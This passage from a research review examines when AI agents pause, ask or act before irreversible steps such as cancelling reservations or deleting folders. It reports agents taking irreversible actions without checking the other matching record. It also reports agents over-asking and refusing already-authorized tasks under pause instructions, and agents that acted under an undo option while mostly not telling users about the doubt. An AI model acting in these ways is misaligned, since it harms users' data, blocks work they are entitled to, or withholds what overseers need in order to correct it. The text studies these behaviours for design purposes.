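Pochampally also turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, where the agent could always ask the user a question. Every model asked less often than when it judged proposed actions in the same scenarios. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The task version left out the proposed action and any mention of permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Even so, designers shouldn't rely on a model's answers about when it would ask to predict how often it will ask during a task.

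### Clues that agents don't follow up

An agent must notice that there is something to check before it can check it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, using requests such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva." There may be two reservations under that name, and they varied how much the search tool revealed about the other one. They ran 16 tasks of this kind on 36 earlier models and on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, the newest available to them in October 2026. The action was irreversible, and the only standing instruction described the agent's role.

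| What the search returns | Earlier models that act | Newest models that act |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no hint of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The earlier models acted far more often after seeing a count of two than after seeing a full list, although both give the agent the same reason to stop. They could have opened the other record with one more search. Runs in which they opened it rarely ended in a cancellation, while about three quarters of the other runs did. The agents chose whether to open the record, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that opening it caused the difference.

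When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the other record rose from 8% to 95%, and the share in which it acted fell from 95% to 3%. It still acted almost every time when only one record matched, so it had become more selective about when to act, not just less likely to act.

Zhao and colleagues also propose a standard for when an agent may act. An action rests on certain claims, such as "only one reservation fits this name". Write φ for the set of possible states of the world in which a claim is true, and σ for the set of states that are consistent with what the agent has observed. Let A contain the claims that the user has settled in answer to a question, and D the claims that the agent has told the user about while they can still undo the action. The agent may act if and only if, for every claim φ,

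$$\sigma\subseteq\varphi\quad\text{or}\quad\varphi\in A\quad\text{or}\quad\varphi\in D.$$

The condition σ ⊆ φ resembles SafeCommit's certificate, because both require the claim to hold under every hypothesis the evidence allows. The condition doesn't take probabilities into account, so the agent must look or ask no matter how unlikely another reservation is. That seems right for cancelling a stranger's flight, but it would lead to many questions about scratch files.

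Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on what caution can achieve. If nothing the agent is allowed to read distinguishes a world with one matching record from a world with two, then before its first question it must act equally often in both. Telling it to be careful can therefore only reduce useful and harmful actions by the same amount. A better probe can reduce harmful actions without reducing useful ones equally.

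They tested such a probe on 87 tasks from tau-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents, after adding a second customer with the same name and zip code. The original lookup tool returns only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Another version of the tool returned nothing until the agent supplied the customer's street. With that version, no agent changed the wrong account, and agents completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% without the second customer. The simulated customer always knew the street and told the truth, but real customers may not.

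Users can also help by stating their assumptions. In a related set of tasks, a user asks the agent to delete a folder that contains one item, and the search result shows the item count. The 27 earlier models that reliably acted on a true claim deleted the folder 67% of the time on average when the user gave no reason, but 28% of the time when the user said it was empty. The false claim gave the agent something specific to check against the record.

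### When the agent can undo the action

Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the reservation test with 13 of the earlier models, this time with an action that could be undone, as the action tool's description stated. The agent also had a tool for restoring the record. Several models that had held back now acted. When the request named another, unambiguous record before the doubtful one, four of them acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often. When the search tool's description warned that it returned only the first match, three acted 29 to 38 points more often.

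An agent may act more often, but the standard above also requires it to tell the user about the doubt. Twelve of the models acted after a count of two, and 11 of those mentioned the other record in at most half of the runs in which they acted. They treated the undo as permission to act, but mostly didn't tell the user why they might want to use it.

In the folder example, moving files to the bin loses most of its advantage if colleagues aren't told. Suppose they learn about the move only half the time, and otherwise lose the results when the system empties the bin. The expected loss from binning shared results is then 51 instead of 2, as with a backup that works half the time, and the bin is better than doing nothing only under models with q above 0.85. Designers who make a reversible step the default should therefore have the software notify the folder's owner automatically instead of relying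 on the agent to do it.

The undo test did not include the newest models, which were much more careful in the irreversible version, so it is unknown whether an undo option would make them less careful.

### Telling an agent to pause

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that agents proceed too readily because developers reward completed tasks. They call the resulting incentive to proceed "compliance bias". Under the usual scoring, an agent that guesses a missing record number may get full marks, while one that stops to ask may get none. In the database tasks of AgentBench, a well-known benchmark, the grader compares only the final table with the correct one, so a lucky guess scores the same as a careful check.

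Their remedy is "informed abstention", in which the agent pauses before its next tool call, names what is missing and identifies a way to get it. If an input is missing, the agent asks for it. If it can't confirm the current state of a system, it makes one limited check and hands the decision to a person if the doubt remains. If it lacks authority for a major change, it states exactly what it plans to do and requests approval. They want benchmarks to credit justified pauses and also measure unnecessary ones.

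Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue about how people should build and score agents, but they haven't shown that scoring causes the behavior, because they didn't train agents under different scoring rules. Their small test of the remedy also complicates the argument. They ran seven models on 144 simulated tasks in human resources and software operations. In 120 tasks the agent lacked something it needed, and in the other 24 the user had supplied it. The table gives results for four of the models under three arrangements: no policy, a written instruction to pause, and a checkpoint, which is separate software that checks each tool call before the call runs.

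| Model | Measure | No policy | Instruction | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Hazardous tasks stopped | 53% | 83% | 90% |
| | Authorized tasks completed | 19 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Hazardous tasks stopped | 62% | 76% | 90% |
| | Authorized tasks completed | 7 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hazardous tasks stopped | 80% | 82% | 91% |
| | Authorized tasks completed | 11 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
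| Llama 3.1 8B | Hazardous tasks stopped | 51% | 63% | 88% |
| | Authorized tasks completed | 22 of 24 | 20 of 24 | 18 of 24 |

Without any instruction to pause, Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 7 of the 24 authorized tasks, which an incentive to proceed can't easily explain. The written instruction to pause made GPT-4o nearly useless, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The checkpoint did much better, but it had the advantage of checking for the same three kinds of gap that the researchers had built into the tasks.

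Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added a line telling the agent to stay within what the user's words authorize, and to ask if more than one record fits. When a count showed two records, the earlier models' average rate of acting fell from 54% to 9%. But with this line, 16 of the 36 models also acted in at most a quarter of runs when there was only one record and nothing to ask about. Only seven models used the line as intended, and six of those usually opened the other record before deciding.

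A precise rule seems to work better. Pochampally gave three models written policies that settled each case, and the models chose correctly between acting and asking 97% to 100% of the time. All six errors were unnecessary questions. A general instruction to be careful leaves the model to decide what counts as doubt, and a precise policy removes the need for that judgment. This explanation is tentative because the three studies used different models and tasks, but it suggests that designers should write "move folders with no recorded owner to the bin and notify the team" instead of "prefer reversible actions".

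### Weighing a question against its cost

An agent that asks about every doubtful folder could take up more of its colleagues' time than it saves. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate whether a question was worth the interruption. The model first assigns a probability b(θ) to each possibility θ for what the user wants or what the facts are. If U(θ, a) is the payoff of action a when θ is true, acting now is worth

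$$V(b)=\max_a\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

For each question x that it might ask, the model then predicts how likely each answer y is, and what its beliefs b_y would be after that answer. With c as the cost of one question to the user, the net value of asking is

$$\text{NetVoI}(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x,b)\,V(b_y)\;-\;V(b)\;-\;c.$$

The agent asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts. Without c, this is the comparison in Good's theorem, and the net value could never be negative if the probabilities were correct.

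Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. They compared it with simpler strategies, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's reported confidence was high enough. In the guessing games, the agent could earn a reward of 1 for identifying an animal or 10 for identifying a patient's illness. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score in these games.

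| Cost per question | Best simpler strategy | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues gave the simpler strategies an advantage by trying nine settings and keeping the best one for each question penalty. Their method needed no such tuning and matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but it lost at the two highest penalties. At a penalty of 0.20, the best strategy was never to ask, which scored 0. An agent that asks only when it expects a net gain should do at least that well on average, so the model probably overestimated the value of its questions. The method also applies the same penalty to the tenth question as to the first, although people may well find the tenth more annoying.

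Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, deal with the estimates directly. In one of their tasks, a model can answer a factual question from memory or look it up first. Looking it up multiplies the reward for a correct answer by γ, a number between 0 and 1. If p₀ is the chance of a correct answer from memory and p₁ the chance after a search, the model should search when

$$\gamma\,p_1\ge p_0.$$

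The model they used, Qwen3-8B, estimated p₀ poorly. They corrected its stated confidence using its record on past questions, which cut the average calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. With the corrected figure in the prompt, the average reward on 1,000 questions rose from 0.283 to 0.293.

In another task, the agent had to read data files of unknown format and could accept a penalty to test its assumptions first. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent always ran a test before its code, however large the penalty. Training with explicit probabilities for the formats raised the reward from 0.259 to 0.268, and the agent began to skip tests that weren't worthwhile.

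These gains are small, but a toy problem suggests that getting the right probabilities is harder for a model than using them. The model had to find a prize in one of three boxes and could pay to check a box before choosing. Although it was a small model, it followed the best strategy 94% of the time when given the probabilities, compared with 23% without them.

Ding and colleagues' reward isn't suitable for irreversible actions, because a wrong answer scores 0, the same as no answer. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a folder is disposable, and a perfect check would reduce the gain from deleting it by a tenth. Under their rule, checking scores 0.90 and deleting at once scores 0.95, so the agent deletes without checking. With the payoffs from the folder example, checking has an expected value of 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, compared with 4.5 for deleting at once.

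Both methods also give the agent a single set of probabilities. None of the experiments in this section gave a language model several explicit models and required them to agree, so there is no direct evidence on how well a language model would follow the unanimity rule. An agent that followed the rule wouldn't always ask more often than an agent with a single model. If the folder's owner is certain to reply and the question costs 3, an agent with only the model q = 0.95 asks. If the plausible set also includes q = 0.10 and the default is inaction, the unanimity rule blocks the question, just as it blocks an inspection when the fee is too high.

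Researchers would also have to decide where the set of models comes from. They could build it by prompting one language model in several ways and keeping every answer, but the answers may differ partly because of the prompts' wording rather than gaps in the evidence. Pochampally found that presenting the same decision in five equivalent ways changed how often a model acted by 4 to 52.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

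Some agents do badly because they start work before they have looked around. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents in simulated households, science labs and crafting games with no task, and measured how many of the important places, objects and possible actions the agents discovered. Agents trained only to complete tasks tended to explore narrowly and repeat themselves. When Ye and colleagues alternated ordinary training with periods that rewarded agents for the share of these they discovered, the agents also became better at their tasks. This reward has no penalty for damage, which is acceptable in a simulation, but on a live drive it would encourage an agent to try everything, with the dangers already described.

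### Pauses in everyday use

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions that its customers' agents took in real work. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi classed more than half of the state-changing tools in their registry as irreversible, but they counted available tools, whereas Anthropic counted uses, including uses that change nothing. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would still have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action.

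The 0.8% is an estimate. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, and Claude could judge each action only from its immediate context. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often undo a change. The figures date from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have since become much more capable.

Anthropic studied whole sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that Claude Code has some sense of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Another 21% were to gather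 test results or other diagnostic information, 13% were to clarify a request, and 11% were to get approval before an action.

As users gained experience with Claude Code, they moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic considers watching and stepping in a reasonable form of oversight and advises against rules that require people to approve every action. But stepping in after an action helps only if somebody knows it happened and can still undo it, so the silence in the undo test is more worrying for these users than for those who approve each step. Other usage data from Anthropic show that people make about 70% of the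 planning decisions in coding sessions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The agent would usually decide whether to delete a particular folder or move it to the bin.

Developers try to shape those decisions through written guidance. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains that agents work with less human oversight than chatbots, so they have more room to misread what a user intends. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) include deploying models that "empower developers and users" and preventing serious harm to users or others. For an agent on a shared drive, the first goal is a reason to finish the clean-up without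 constant questions, and the second is a reason to stop before an irreversible deletion.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under it, models should serve what people value, within firm limits, and instructions are usually the clearest signal of that. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgment for situations that instructions don't cover. The folder example is such a case, since the user asked for more space and said nothing about a colleague's results. The agent has to notice that gap before it can use judgment. In the reservation test, the newest models noticed such gaps when a tool reported another record, but when the tool gave no hint, they cancelled the booking at least 93% of the time.
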